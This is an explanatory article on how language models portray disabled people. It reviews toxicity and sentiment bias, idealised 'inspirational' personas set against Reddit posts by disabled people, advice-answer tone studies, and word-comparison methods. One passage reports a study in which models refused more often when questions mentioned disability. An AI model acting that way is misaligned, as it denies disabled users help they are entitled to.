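# Stereotypes about disability in language models, and how positive framing can exclude

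## Disability, ableism and how a model's portrayal of people is studied

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People use these models to write stories, profiles and social media posts, some of which describe disabled people or are written in a disabled person's voice. Researchers have studied these portrayals since about 2020, first looking for hostility and later also examining friendly text, because it too can rest on a stereotype. *Applying the Stereotype Content Model to assess disability bias* (Herold, Waller and Kushalnagar, 2022) defines a stereotype as a generalised belief, positive or negative, about the attributes of a group.

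Suppose someone asks a model to introduce itself on social media as a blind person, and it writes: "Hello, everyone! I'm blind, and I'm so grateful for this community. Some days are hard, but every walk with my cane reminds me how strong we are. Let's keep working for a more accessible world!" The user then asks for a post by "a person", with no mention of disability, and the model writes: "Hello, everyone! I got through my first week at the new job and celebrated with noodles and an old action film. On Sunday I'm planting tomatoes. Does anyone know a good pub quiz near the station?"

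Both posts are cheerful. The one about the new job also mentions a meal, a film, a garden and a plan for an evening out, while the blind writer's post covers only blindness, gratitude and the cause of accessible streets. Nothing in it is unkind, and many blind people do care about accessible streets. But a reader who knew blind people only through posts like this wouldn't learn that they also start jobs and watch old films.

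### Disability and ableism

About 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Disability* (2023). The term covers conditions as different as blindness, depression, dementia and spinal cord injury.

Scholars disagree about what disability is, and the disagreement affects what counts as a good portrayal. The medical model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* describes it, attributes the disadvantages of disabled people to the state of their bodies and minds. On this view, if a wheelchair user cannot get into a library, the cause is the spinal injury and the obvious response is treatment. Few people defend this view outright, but doctors and philosophers often slip into it when they overlook a person's surroundings. The social model attributes the disadvantages to the relation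 between the person and a society that excludes them. On this view, the wheelchair user cannot get in because the library has steps and no ramp. In 1976 the Union of the Physically Impaired against Segregation, a British group, gave an influential statement of this model, declaring that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". The group used "impairment" for the bodily condition and "disability" for the disadvantage that society adds.

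Some version of the social model now dominates legislation and the social sciences, though its stronger forms have critics. Some argue that it understates the effects of impairments themselves; for example, a ramp does not take away chronic pain. Defenders reply that the British campaigners never denied this and only wanted to reserve the word "disability" for exclusion. Other critics doubt that body and society can be separated so neatly, since buildings and prejudices partly determine which bodily differences people call impairments. The World Health Organization (WHO) takes a middle position, that disability results from a health condition together with personal and environmental factors. Its *Disability and health* lists negative attitudes, inaccessible transport and limited social support among these factors.

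In 2000 John Swain and Sally French proposed another account, the affirmative model, which treats disability as a different way of living in the world, with both advantages and disadvantages, and does not start from tragedy or injustice. On this view, a happy post by a blind persona is not false merely because it is happy, but a post made up entirely of gratitude and resolve omits much of that mixture of advantages and disadvantages.

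Ableism is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people, including the assumption that a nondisabled body or mind is the proper standard. WHO counts it among the causes of disabled people's poorer health, along with stigma and exclusion from education and employment. Ableism can coexist with positive views of disabled people. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people call children with Down syndrome friendly, affectionate and cheerful, but which also finds hesitation about having these children in regular classrooms.

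Some disabled people prefer people-first wording ("people with disabilities"), and others prefer identity-first wording ("disabled people"). Sharif, McCall and Bolante surveyed 519 disabled people in 23 countries about these preferences in *Should I Say "Disabled People" or "People with Disabilities"?* (2022). The IRIS Center's *Language Preferences*, a guide from Vanderbilt University, recommends asking the person concerned which wording they prefer.

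### How a model comes to speak as someone

Developers build a language model in stages. First they have it predict the next word across a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers when the prediction is off. The model learns grammar, facts and other patterns in the text this way. If the text mentions blindness mainly beside misfortune, the model will tend to continue a sentence about a blind person with misfortune. Next, people choose which of the model's answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the model towards those. Developers also set rules on insulting or dangerous content, train the model to follow them, and may add filters that block or alter a reply. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) point out in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* that companies rarely disclose the detailed instructions or thresholds. An outsider who notices a warm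 tone can therefore seldom tell which stage produced it.

A persona is a person that a user asks a model to describe or speak as. Software designers have long used personas, fictional users who stand in for real ones during planning. Some designers now have models write them, because research with real users takes time and money. A stereotyped persona can mislead the designers who rely on it.

Researchers use persona prompts to study how a model portrays people. Bombieri and colleagues tell a model, for example, "Imagine you are a person with blindness", and ask it to write a social media post introducing itself and describing what it did that day. They keep the instruction open because a more detailed prompt might itself introduce a stereotype. They also repeat each prompt because the model's response varies between runs, which makes a single post weak evidence.

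Researchers need something to compare the resulting texts with. Linguists call a form marked when it carries an explicit sign, such as the -s in "dogs", and unmarked when it carries none, as in "dog". Similarly, a marked group of people is one that speakers name as different, and an unmarked group is the default. A newspaper may write "a blind lawyer" but hardly ever "a sighted lawyer", because readers assume that a lawyer can see. In studies of disability, the unmarked group is represented by a generic persona, which the prompt describes only as "a person". That prompt doesn't rule out a disabled person, but researchers treat the result as the nondisabled comparison because it shows whom the model writes about by default.

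In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) turned this idea into a method that doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which words are stereotypes. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 personas of different races and genders, then searched for words that distinguished each marked group from the defaults, which they took to be white people and men. For each word, they calculated the logarithm of the ratio between its odds of appearing in the marked texts and its odds in the unmarked texts. They adjusted this estimate using word counts from the rest of the collection, so that rare words would not rank highly by chance. They then divided the estimate by its standard error to get a z-score and kept the words that scored above 1.96, a common threshold for statistical significance.

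That last feature proved useful, because many of the words were compliments. Personas of Black women, for example, emphasized strength and resilience. When Cheng and colleagues checked the texts against an existing list of stereotypes about Black people, they found "tall" and "athletic" but none of the insulting entries, so a search for insults would have found nothing. Human volunteers had answered the same prompt in an earlier study, and their texts contained fewer of the listed stereotypes than the models' did, even though any prompt that names a group invites the writer to dwell on the group. The experiment covered only race and gender, and Bombieri and colleagues later applied the approach to disability.

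### Harm by depiction and harm by decision

Representational harm comes from the way a text or image depicts a group. Researchers distinguish it from allocative harm, which is the denial of a job, service or resource. If a hiring program ranks a deaf applicant below an equally qualified hearing one, the applicant loses a chance of work, and an auditor can count such losses. If a model keeps inventing deaf characters who do nothing but raise awareness of deafness, no particular deaf person immediately loses anything. Any harm is harder to prove because it depends on how the text affects readers. They may come to expect certain things of deaf people, and deaf readers may not recognize themselves in the characters.

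Studies have also found unequal treatment. Bombieri and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 discriminated against disabled candidates when it suggested the best people for a job, and another in which models made more factual errors and refused more often when questions mentioned disability. A developer could fix both problems and still have a model whose disabled personas are all alike. Stereotyped portrayal and unequal treatment can also occur in the same text. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines hiring scenarios written by models, which contain both a description of a candidate and a decision about employment.

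### From negative scores to positive ones

The early studies found overt negativity toward disability. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, ran short sentences through Perspective API, a tool that rates the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 1.

| Who the sentence mentions | "I am ..." | "I will fight for ..." |
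|---|---|---|
| a person / people | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| blind | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| deaf | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| with mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |

None of these sentences is insulting, and half are promises of support. Sentences this short make the effect look larger than it usually is. The team also took 1,000 sentences from the discussion site Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with phrases about disability. Phrases that disability and accessibility organisations recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the toxicity score by only 0.007 on average, though by more for some disabilities. Discouraged phrases, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. Even small shifts can matter in moderation. Disabled people talk about disability more than others do, so a biased filter would hold back more of their comments.

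Hutchinson and colleagues found a similar slant in BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words. They had it complete sentences about disabled people, then rated how positive or negative each suggested word was in the neutral sentence "A person is ...", so that the rating reflected the word alone. For most of the disability phrases, BERT suggested negative words more often than it did when the sentence had no such phrase. The slant may come from what people write. In a public collection of online comments, guns, homelessness and drugs came up far more often in comments about mental illness than in other comments.

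Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, found similar behaviour in programs that rate the sentiment of a text from -1 to +1. One of them, TextBlob, gave 0 to a sentence about a tall neighbour and -0.50 to the same sentence about a blind neighbour. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2022), in *A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities*, reported that BERT completed "a man has" with "changed" and "a deafblind man has" with "died". The average effect was much smaller, a drop of 0.06 on the same scale for both BERT and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The team also tested word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and in most of these, terms such as "non-disabled" lowered the scores as well. They attribute this to people seldom using such terms outside conversations about disability.

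Li and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 wrote more positively about disability than GPT-3.5, and Bombieri and colleagues think developers' efforts to remove bias are the likely reason. Li and colleagues measured tone with VADER, a program that rates text using a dictionary of emotional words. VADER's bias does not explain the result, because it makes writing about disability look more negative than it is. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) showed in *Automated Ableism* that clinical disability terms lower a VADER score by 0.25 on average.

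Li and colleagues warned that the warmer tone could perpetuate inspiration porn, the activist Stella Young's term for presenting disabled people as inspiring because of their disability, for the benefit of nondisabled audiences. In the same year, Wu and Ebling's *Investigating Ableism in LLMs through Multi-turn Conversation* asked models for short biographies and then told them to add a disability. The models tended to highlight the disability in a way that readers could find patronising.

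Negative associations also persisted. Bombieri and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and two other models answered questionnaires as disabled people, and reported less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Some of this may reflect real disadvantage, since WHO reports that disabled people face exclusion from school and work, so it is hard to classify as prejudice. Toxicity tools in 2020 had rated harmless sentences as too toxic, but in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), newer classifiers and language models rated ableist social media comments as less toxic than disabled people did.

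By then, a rising sentiment score was no longer good evidence that portrayals were improving. VADER would probably rate the blind writer's post about community and the other writer's post about noodles and tomatoes as equally positive. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what each post is about and know what disabled people write when they speak for themselves. Bombieri and colleagues therefore compared their models' personas with Reddit posts by disabled people.

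## Positive tone: model-written disabled personas beside posts by disabled people

Bombieri and colleagues compared their models' disabled personas with Reddit posts by disabled people and found the personas far more cheerful. The researchers took this as a sign that language models idealise disability. The gap is large, but how well it supports that conclusion depends on how cheerfully the same models write about non-disabled people, and on whether Reddit is a fair standard.

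### Idealisation, toxic positivity and overcompensation

Idealisation is one of three terms Bombieri and colleagues use for portrayals that are too positive. It means portraying a group only through flattering traits, such as beauty, grace or strength. An idealised deaf character is patient, wise and brave, and never bored or petty. If every deaf character is like this, readers stop seeing deaf people as individuals.

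Toxic positivity means using positive language to deny or play down hardship, especially by treating optimism or resilience as a substitute for dealing with injustice. For example, a wheelchair user in a story might find no ramp at the town hall and decide that a good attitude matters more than a ramp. The story then presents the missing ramp as a lesson in character instead of a fault that someone has to fix.

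Overcompensation happens when a model steers away from negative bias and overshoots, heaping on praise until the person is no longer believable.

The three faults can occur together, but they are different. A writer could idealise the deaf character in a story that contains no hardship. The wheelchair user could be a grumpy, unremarkable man who makes one upbeat remark about the stairs, which would be toxic positivity without idealisation. Overcompensation describes how a text came about, so a reader can't confirm it from the text alone. A sentiment score doesn't distinguish between the three.

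### How the comparison worked

Each prompt began "Imagine you are [PERSON]" and then told the model to write a social media post introducing itself and doing some [ACTIVITY]. Bombieri and colleagues filled the first slot with a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. For the second slot they also had six options:

- sharing experiences related to the disability
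- sharing the day's emotions
- sharing the day's thoughts
- sharing the day's activities
- asking the community a question or for a suggestion
- commenting on the day's events

They ran each of the resulting 36 prompts ten times, which gave 360 posts per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, from late 2023.

They collected the human-written posts, published up to 2024, from six Reddit forums: r/disability and one forum for each of the five named conditions. They wanted only first-person posts in which the author mentions their own disability, so they used Mixtral to filter out posts by parents, doctors and researchers. Mixtral was right only 78% of the time, so three people read a random sample of the posts that had passed and removed the mistakes. The three agreed closely on a trial batch of 50 posts, with a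 Fleiss' kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 1,250 posts remained, 352 from r/disability and between 165 and 204 from each of the other forums.

They then measured tone automatically in three ways. VADER, the dictionary-based program that earlier studies of disability had used, gave each post a sentiment score from -1 to +1. They counted posts scoring above 0.05 as positive and those below -0.05 as negative. Only two posts, both from Reddit, fell into the narrow neutral band between these cut-offs. The resulting percentages give the share of posts that were positive, with a mildly hopeful post counting the same as a euphoric one.

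The second measure used EmoLex, a list that links words to eight emotions: anger, fear, sadness, disgust, joy, trust, surprise and anticipation. For each post, they calculated

share of an emotion = (words linked to that emotion) ÷ (words linked to any emotion)

and averaged the shares over all posts. The method ignores context. In "I'm not happy", it counts "happy" and overlooks "not".

Finally, a classifier labelled each text as showing no, moderate or severe depression. The classifier had won a 2022 competition for detecting depression in social media posts. Its labels describe the wording of a post and are not a diagnosis of its author.

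### What the posts were like

VADER rated 99.72% of GPT-4o-mini's disability posts as positive, all but one of 360. Gemini had the lowest share of the three models, at 96.39%, or all but 13. The Reddit posts by disabled people were mixed, with 53.06% rated negative and almost as many rated positive.

The emotion words followed the same pattern. Reddit users used more words linked to anger, disgust, fear and sadness, while the models used more words linked to joy, trust, surprise and anticipation.

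The classifier found signs of severe depression in 20.42% of the Reddit posts and of moderate depression in another 26.26%. It found no signs of severe depression in any model's posts, and signs of moderate depression in 15 of Gemini's (4.17%), one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o-mini's. *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2025), an earlier conference version of the study, adds that these few cases occurred only when the prompt asked for a person with depression. Each model wrote 60 such posts, so the classifier found signs of moderate depression in a quarter of Gemini's and still none of GPT-4o-mini's. On Reddit, signs of depression appeared in all six forums.

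Bombieri and colleagues also read the posts and noticed that the models kept telling the same story, in which a challenge leads to growth and growth leads to acceptance. Gemini's autistic persona, for example, first explains that loud noises overwhelm it, certain textures are uncomfortable and being around people tires it out. It then says, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents", and ends by inviting readers to build a more inclusive world. Mixtral's depressed persona describes days when getting out of bed is hard, then admires the resilience of the human spirit and assures readers that they are not alone.

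The model-written posts mention hardship early and resolve it before the end. VADER gives each post a single score, which doesn't show this shift. Many of the Reddit posts have no such resolution. One writer on r/autism reports being "so close to a meltdown at all times" and unable to face simple tasks, and the post ends without any improvement.

This part of the evidence is suggestive but thin, because the team did not count how many posts follow the arc and no disabled readers judged them. Real posts can also contain growth. A writer on r/blind recalls hating every blind classmate at school and then admits, "I was just pointing at myself," though this insight comes without the uplifting finish.

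### How much of the cheer is about disability?

A model might write cheerfully about everyone, not only disabled people. To check this, Bombieri and colleagues had each model write another 360 posts as a generic persona, "a person" with no stated disability. They kept the same activities but changed the prompt about experiences of disability to one about experiences related to "your status".

These posts were also almost all positive, and almost none showed signs of depression. For example, Gemini's generic persona does yoga and laundry, cooks pasta, and calls it a perfect day. Much of the cheer in the disability posts therefore seems to come from how these models write social media introductions for any persona. The comparison with Reddit could not have shown this because it had no nondisabled group.

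The emotion words differed between the two kinds of persona. The table shows the statistically significant changes in each emotion's share when the prompt named a disability.

| Emotion | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | lower | lower | lower |
| Anticipation | lower | lower | lower |
| Sadness | higher | higher | higher |
| Anger | higher | higher | no clear change |
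| Fear | no clear change | higher | higher |
| Disgust | lower | higher | higher |
| Surprise | lower | no clear change | lower |
| Trust | higher | higher | no clear change |

All three models wrote with less joy and more sadness as disabled people than as people in general. One would expect the opposite if the models flattered disabled people in particular. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models idealise disability but also associate it with negative emotions, which they think the models picked up from writing on the web.

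The emotion list may have produced some of this difference. EmoLex includes "disability", "blindness" and "palsy" among its emotion words, and a post by a blind persona can hardly avoid the word "blindness". Suppose a post has 20 emotion words, of which eight express joy (40%) and one expresses sadness (5%). If "blindness" is listed under sadness, adding it twice lowers joy's share to 36% and raises sadness's to 14%, even though the writer's feelings haven't changed. The differences were also modest, and the overall emotional profiles of the two sets looked broadly similar. Until someone repeats the count without the names of the conditions, the extra sadness is weak evidence about how the models portray disabled people.

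The arc is better evidence that the models treat disability differently, because it was largely absent from the generic posts. Those posts tend to list the events of a single day and don't build towards a lesson. The study's comparison of words and topics is also better evidence, because work and leisure appeared mostly in the generic personas' posts.

Bombieri and colleagues also argue that equally cheerful text can harm some groups more than others. Nobody is likely to mind if an invented hiker has a perfect day, but if an invented person with depression has one every time, readers who live with depression may feel excluded by the text. This is plausible, but the study did not test effects on readers.

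### Is Reddit a fair standard?

Showing that models distort disabled life also requires a reliable picture of that life, and Bombieri and colleagues took theirs from Reddit, where people's reasons for posting affect the tone. Tavchioski, Robnik-Šikonja and Pollak (2023), in *Detection of depression on social networks using transformers and ensembles*, note that people with depression use social media to express their thoughts and to ask for help. Someone having a good week has less need to do either. Bombieri and colleagues reply that the forums' own descriptions present them as places to share experiences and make friends, not to vent, but members don't necessarily use them that way.

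The negative tone of the human posts is not explained by r/depression alone, which is one of the six forums and supplied 204 posts, about a sixth of the total. Even if all 204 were negative, about 44% of the posts from the other five forums were too. Similarly, even if the classifier found depression in every r/depression post, it also found it in about 36% of the rest. Without that forum, a slight majority of the human posts might have been positive, but it would look just as odd that the models' posts were almost uniformly positive. The models' posts also include the same proportion about depression, since one persona in six was a person with depression.

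The way the team selected posts matters more. They kept only posts in which the author mentions a disability, in forums about disability. If a blind man writes about his sourdough in a baking forum, his post never enters the sample. The collection shows how disabled people write when disability is on their minds, which is often when something has gone wrong. The models were instead writing introductions for social media in general, where most people try to make a good impression, and the prompt never mentioned a support forum. For a closer comparison, researchers could tell the model to write for r/blind, or collect disabled people's posts from places where they introduce themselves.

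There is no sample of Reddit posts by nondisabled people either. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that such posts are hard to find because people rarely announce that they are not disabled. Without that sample, the 53% has no baseline. If half the posts in forums for new parents or job seekers are also negative, the figure reflects Reddit more than disability. In the conference version, they add that some of the posters may be bots or people pretending to be disabled.

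VADER's bias against disability terms also contributes some of the negativity. Venkit and colleagues found this bias in real sentences from r/disability and Twitter. The sentences averaged -0.27 with clinical terms and -0.13 with everyday ones such as "deaf", but scored neutral without any such term. Some Reddit posts may therefore have fallen below the cut-off because they named the poster's condition. The bias can't account for the whole gap, because the models' posts name the same conditions and still scored as positive.

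These objections weaken the claim that the Reddit posts show what disabled life is really like. They do less to weaken the criticism of the models, because the tone of the models' writing hardly varied, while the tone of the posts did, even in forums that attract people with problems.

### How disabled people rate their own lives

Research on quality of life is more positive than the forum posts. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outside observers assume that daily life with such disabilities is undesirable.

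Later studies found similar ratings in particular groups. The British study *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports that over 70% of stroke survivors in the team's earlier research rated their health as good or excellent, although most of them still had some disability. Participants in *Psychological Quality of Life in People with Physical Disability* also reported good psychological quality of life.

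People without a disability often underestimate how good life with one can be. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a 1994 study in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia, a paralysis affecting all four limbs, rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency staff thought they would give that rating if they were paralyzed in the same way. The fact sheet comes from Not Dead Yet, a disability rights group that opposes assisted suicide and had a reason to choose encouraging studies. But the mistake has a known explanation. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, healthy people who imagine a disability think only about what would change and underestimate how far people adapt. The review also concludes that differences in how disabled people use rating scales can't be the main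 reason for the mismatch.

This should make researchers cautious about treating the saddest posts as the most authentic. A reader who finds a contented blind persona unbelievable may be making the same mistake as the emergency staff.

Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, questioned whether the paradox exists. A later Australian study, *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, summarises the objection as being that social support, money, personal outlook and ways of coping could explain the high ratings. The objection does not dispute the ratings themselves, but if it is right, there is nothing paradoxical about a disabled person with good friends and a decent income being satisfied with life.

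The Australian study also reviews research that follows people over time, which is less encouraging. Becoming disabled can lower well-being and mental health, and some people decline over the long term. The drop tends to be steeper for people who become disabled when young or old than for those who become disabled in mid-life. A survey at a single point in time mixes people who have adapted with people who have not.

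*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people living with a feeding tube and ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body, disputes Albrecht and Devlieger's assumption that people arrive at their ratings by weighing the good against the bad. It found that people answer by naming the good things they still experience, and treat their impairments as facts of life. On this account, someone can call life good in an interview, write a despairing post about pain the same evening, and be sincere in both.

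The positive answers from 1999 also complicate the charge of stereotyping, because some disabled people describe their own lives in terms that would look like a cliché if a model had written them. *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* reports that the factors behind these answers included a focus on remaining abilities, new ways of coping and being an inspiration to others. People who gave negative answers often mentioned pain and fatigue.

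One contented persona is therefore not evidence of distortion. The problem appears across the full set of 360 posts. In the 1999 interviews, nearly half of the people with moderate to serious disabilities did not call their quality of life good. The percentages can't be compared directly, because rating one's life is different from the tone of a post, but the models' personas agree with one another far more than the people in the interviews or on the forums did.

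### When people ask for advice

In answers to practical questions, by contrast, mentioning a disability made the tone more negative. Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, tested 21 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 234 ordinary questions with GPT-4o's help and checked them by hand, then made nine more versions of each, one per kind of disability. For example, "What should I know before going on a cruise?" became a question from a traveller with mobility impairments.

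Panda and colleagues scored the answers with VADER and counted a pair as worse when the answer about disability scored at least 5% lower than the ordinary one (0.76 or less against 0.80, for example). Between 50% and 62% of pairs were worse, depending on the model, with GPT-4o at 51% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59%. This count leaves out pairs in which the tone improved, so a figure near 50% doesn't by itself show that the tone was worse overall. They therefore also compared the average scores, and found a significant drop in every model.

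The rate was highest for questions about hearing impairments (67%) and lowest for those about mental health and behavioural disorders (44%). It was higher for questions about travel and hospitality (66%) than for those about finance (47%). These figures are shares of pairs, so they don't show how far the tone fell.

A lower score does not necessarily mean a worse attitude. Any answer about hearing loss has to use terms that VADER scores as negative. Good advice may also sound less positive. An ordinary answer about cruises might describe beaches and buffets, while a useful answer for a wheelchair user might warn that some ports have no accessible gangway. Many of the questions also did not come from disabled people. Some came from teachers or parents, and one asked how AI could help detect mental disorders in patients.

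The results agree with the persona study more than they seem to. In both, the models' tone was somewhat darker when a prompt mentioned disability. The personas still came across as cheerful because social media introductions are much more cheerful to begin with, and because Bombieri and colleagues compared them with Reddit posts. Whether a model's writing about disability is "too positive" or "too negative" depends on the task and on what researchers compare the writing with.

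A polite or cheerful answer may also hide what a model assumes about the person asking. In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave the AccessEval questions to eight open models and told them to guess the asker's gender, income, education and other traits. Most of the models tended to guess a high income. But when the question mentioned a mobility impairment, two small models often guessed a low one: Meta's Llama 3.2 3B did so 93% of the time and Ministral 8B 41% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models made this guess much less often. The prompt offered only two options for each trait, which pushes a model towards a stereotype. Models could refuse to answer, though, and Phi 4 Mini usually did. The study didn't measure tone, so its results don't show whether such guesses affect the answers users receive.

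These findings all describe models from 2023 to early 2025. Bombieri and colleagues warn that their results may change as companies update the models and their safeguards. Nobody appears to have repeated either the persona comparison or AccessEval on 2026 models, though doing so would not be difficult because both teams have published their data.

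## Missing topics: work and leisure in the lives of disabled personas

The models' disabled personas differed from their generic ones in the topics they wrote about as well as in tone. Bombieri and colleagues argue that the disabled personas' posts neglect much of ordinary life.

Erasure means leaving out a group, or ordinary parts of its members' lives, and it can happen without a single hostile sentence. If a local newspaper mentions a street only when there is a burglary, every report can be accurate, but readers will still get a false idea of the street because the reports leave out the people who hold weddings and repair bicycles there.

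An omission like this doesn't show in a single text, because a 200-word post about tactile paving by a blind persona has little room for other topics. Even a large set of posts that rarely mention jobs proves little, because people may seldom mention their jobs when they introduce themselves. Researchers need comparison texts to see how often the topic normally comes up. Bombieri and colleagues used two sets. The posts that the same models wrote for generic personas show what changes when a prompt names a disability. The Reddit posts show what disabled people bring up themselves.

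### How the word comparison works

The team found the topics by looking for words that appeared more often in one set of posts than in another, as Cheng and colleagues had done for race and gender. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) developed the method in *Fightin' Words* to study how Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate differed when they spoke about abortion.

Simpler methods gave them poor results. Subtracting one party's word counts from the other's favours the party that speaks more. Subtracting shares of all words favours common words, and put "to" at the top of the Democratic list. Ratios favour rare words. The odds of using "baby" were 5.4 times higher for Republicans, which says something about the debate, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times higher. Monroe and colleagues therefore took into account how certain each ratio was:

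1. Count how often the word occurs in each set, and how many words each set contains.
2. Add a small number, called the prior, to the word's count in each set. This prevents an infinite ratio when a word never occurs in one of them.
3. Calculate the word's odds in each set, which are its count divided by the count of all other words.
4. Take the natural logarithm of both odds and subtract one from the other. A result of 0 means that both sets use the word equally.
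5. Divide this difference by its standard error, which is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the word's two counts after step 2. The result is the z-score.

A z-score above 1.96 marks a word as distinctive of the first set, and one below -1.96 marks it as distinctive of the second. If a word were equally likely in both sets, its z-score would still fall outside these limits by chance about 5% of the time.

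Suppose the generic posts and the disability posts each contain 100,000 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 5,000. The prior adds 1 to the count of every word, so each total becomes 105,000. "Concert" occurs 40 times in the generic posts and 20 times in the disability posts. Its odds are 41 to 104,959 in the first set and 21 to 104,979 in the second, and their logarithms differ by 0.669. The standard error is √(1/41 + 1/21), or 0.268, which gives a z-score of 2.5. The table compares this result with two other invented examples.

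| Word | Generic posts | Disability posts | Difference in log-odds | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concert | 40 | 20 | 0.669 | 0.268 | 2.5 |
| kayak | 4 | 2 | 0.511 | 0.730 | 0.7 |
| day | 400 | 340 | 0.163 | 0.074 | 2.2 |

"Kayak" is also twice as common in the generic posts, but six occurrences are too few to rule out chance. "Day" passes the threshold even though the generic posts use it only 18% more often. A z-score shows how confident one can be that a difference exists, so even a small difference can have a high score. It doesn't show how many posts mention a topic.

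### Disabled personas beside generic ones

Bombieri and colleagues pooled the posts from their three models, which date from 2023 and 2024, into two sets, with 1,080 posts by disabled personas and 1,080 by generic personas. The disabled personas' distinctive words included "inclusion" (z-score 9.25), "accessible" (6.72), "proud" (5.94) and "strength" (3.2), but also "struggle" (4.72) and "isolated" (3.62). The generic personas' distinctive words included "profession" (3.74), "productivity" (3.39) and "career" (2.32), as well as "sunset" (4.67), "adventure" (3.23), "dinner" (2.88) and "festival" (2.32).

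The team concluded that the models disproportionately associate careers and entertainment with nondisabled people. Two sentences in the article mistakenly say the opposite, but its abstract and word tables support this conclusion.

In the posts, GPT-4o-mini's generic persona drinks an espresso, writes in a journal, hikes through a nature reserve and meets friends for avocado toast. Mixtral's generic persona, Marie, fits a forest walk, a museum, an online lecture and a home-cooked meal into one day. GPT-4o-mini's blind persona also has passions, but one of the biggest is "sharing my experiences and advocating for accessibility and inclusion".

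The main tables are a poor guide to how strong this pattern is, because they contain only words that EmoLex, the emotion dictionary, links to an emotion. They can therefore include "job" but not "work". The leisure finding looks stronger in the appendix's full lists, where the generic personas' distinctive words include "hiking" (8.58), "photography" (6.95), "sourdough" (6.68), "recipes" (5.69) and "travel" (4.18). Work-related words are also part of the pattern, though with lower scores: "work" (3.65), "deadlines" (2.95), "engineer" (2.49) and "colleague" (2.12).

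The word "career" is weak evidence. About a dozen words in the full list have the same score of 2.32, including "carbon", "hiker" and the hashtags "momlife" and "zerowaste". Words get the same score when their counts match, and hashtags like these can't have been very frequent, so "career" was probably fairly rare even in the generic posts.

There is also reason for some caution about the topic labels. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under study, proposed up to ten topics for each list and then assigned the words to them one at a time, without seeing the sentences they came from. The researchers corrected the result by hand, but some odd assignments remain. The three highest-scoring words under "Work and Career" are "wait" (7.22), "status" (5.7) and "relevant" (5.69). "Wait" probably comes from personas who "can't wait" to meet everyone. The highest-scoring word under "Entertainment and Fun"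 is "pop" (9.66), which could refer to music or to popping into the comments.

### What the prompts may have caused

Only the generic personas were asked to write about experiences "related to your status". "Status" and "related" (6.14) probably rank high among their words because the models repeated the prompt. People often describe their status by naming their job or saying that they have children, so the same question may also have led the models to use the words "profession" and "parenthood" (2.65). A sixth of the generic posts were responses to this question, which is enough to put a rare word above the threshold.

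Some generic posts also seem to have been templates with blanks. The full list includes "eg" (8.29), "insert" (8.2), "hobbyinterest" (2.81) and "interestshobbies" (2.79), which look like the remains of phrases such as "[insert hobby/interest, e.g. hiking]" after a program removed the punctuation. The words "a person" give a model very little information, so it may leave the details to the user. A post with a blank for a profession doesn't describe a persona with a career, and the score for "hiking" may come partly from suggestions in brackets.

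A difference in post length can also make a topic look missing. The disability posts averaged 238 tokens (roughly, words) and the generic posts 178. Suppose that "weekend" occurred 200 times in each set. The disabled personas would mention weekends just as often, but the word would make up a smaller share of their longer posts and get a z-score of about 2.9 in favour of the generic personas. The method would then count weekends as a missing topic, even though the disabled personas had only added something about disability.

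Length can't explain the strongest results, though. To reach 8.58 through length alone, "hiking" would have to occur about 1,800 times in each set of 1,080 posts.

A larger uncertainty is whether the shift is specific to disability. Naming any characteristic in a prompt invites text about it, so a persona described as "a left-handed person" or "a nurse" would presumably also write more about left-handedness or nursing and less about other topics. The study included no such persona. Wording can matter too. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that the way a prompt elicits a persona can substantially change how the model portrays it.

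Monroe and colleagues avoided a similar problem by comparing speeches on a single topic instead of pooling everything the senators said. Bombieri and colleagues could likewise compare the posts prompt by prompt. For example, one prompt asked both disabled and generic personas for "the activities you did today", and nothing in that task called for a paragraph about disability.

It would also help to count the share of posts in which the persona mentions a job or a pastime, excluding the "status" prompt and the forms. The shift away from leisure is probably real, but its size is unknown. The evidence of a shift away from work comes from fewer and rarer words.

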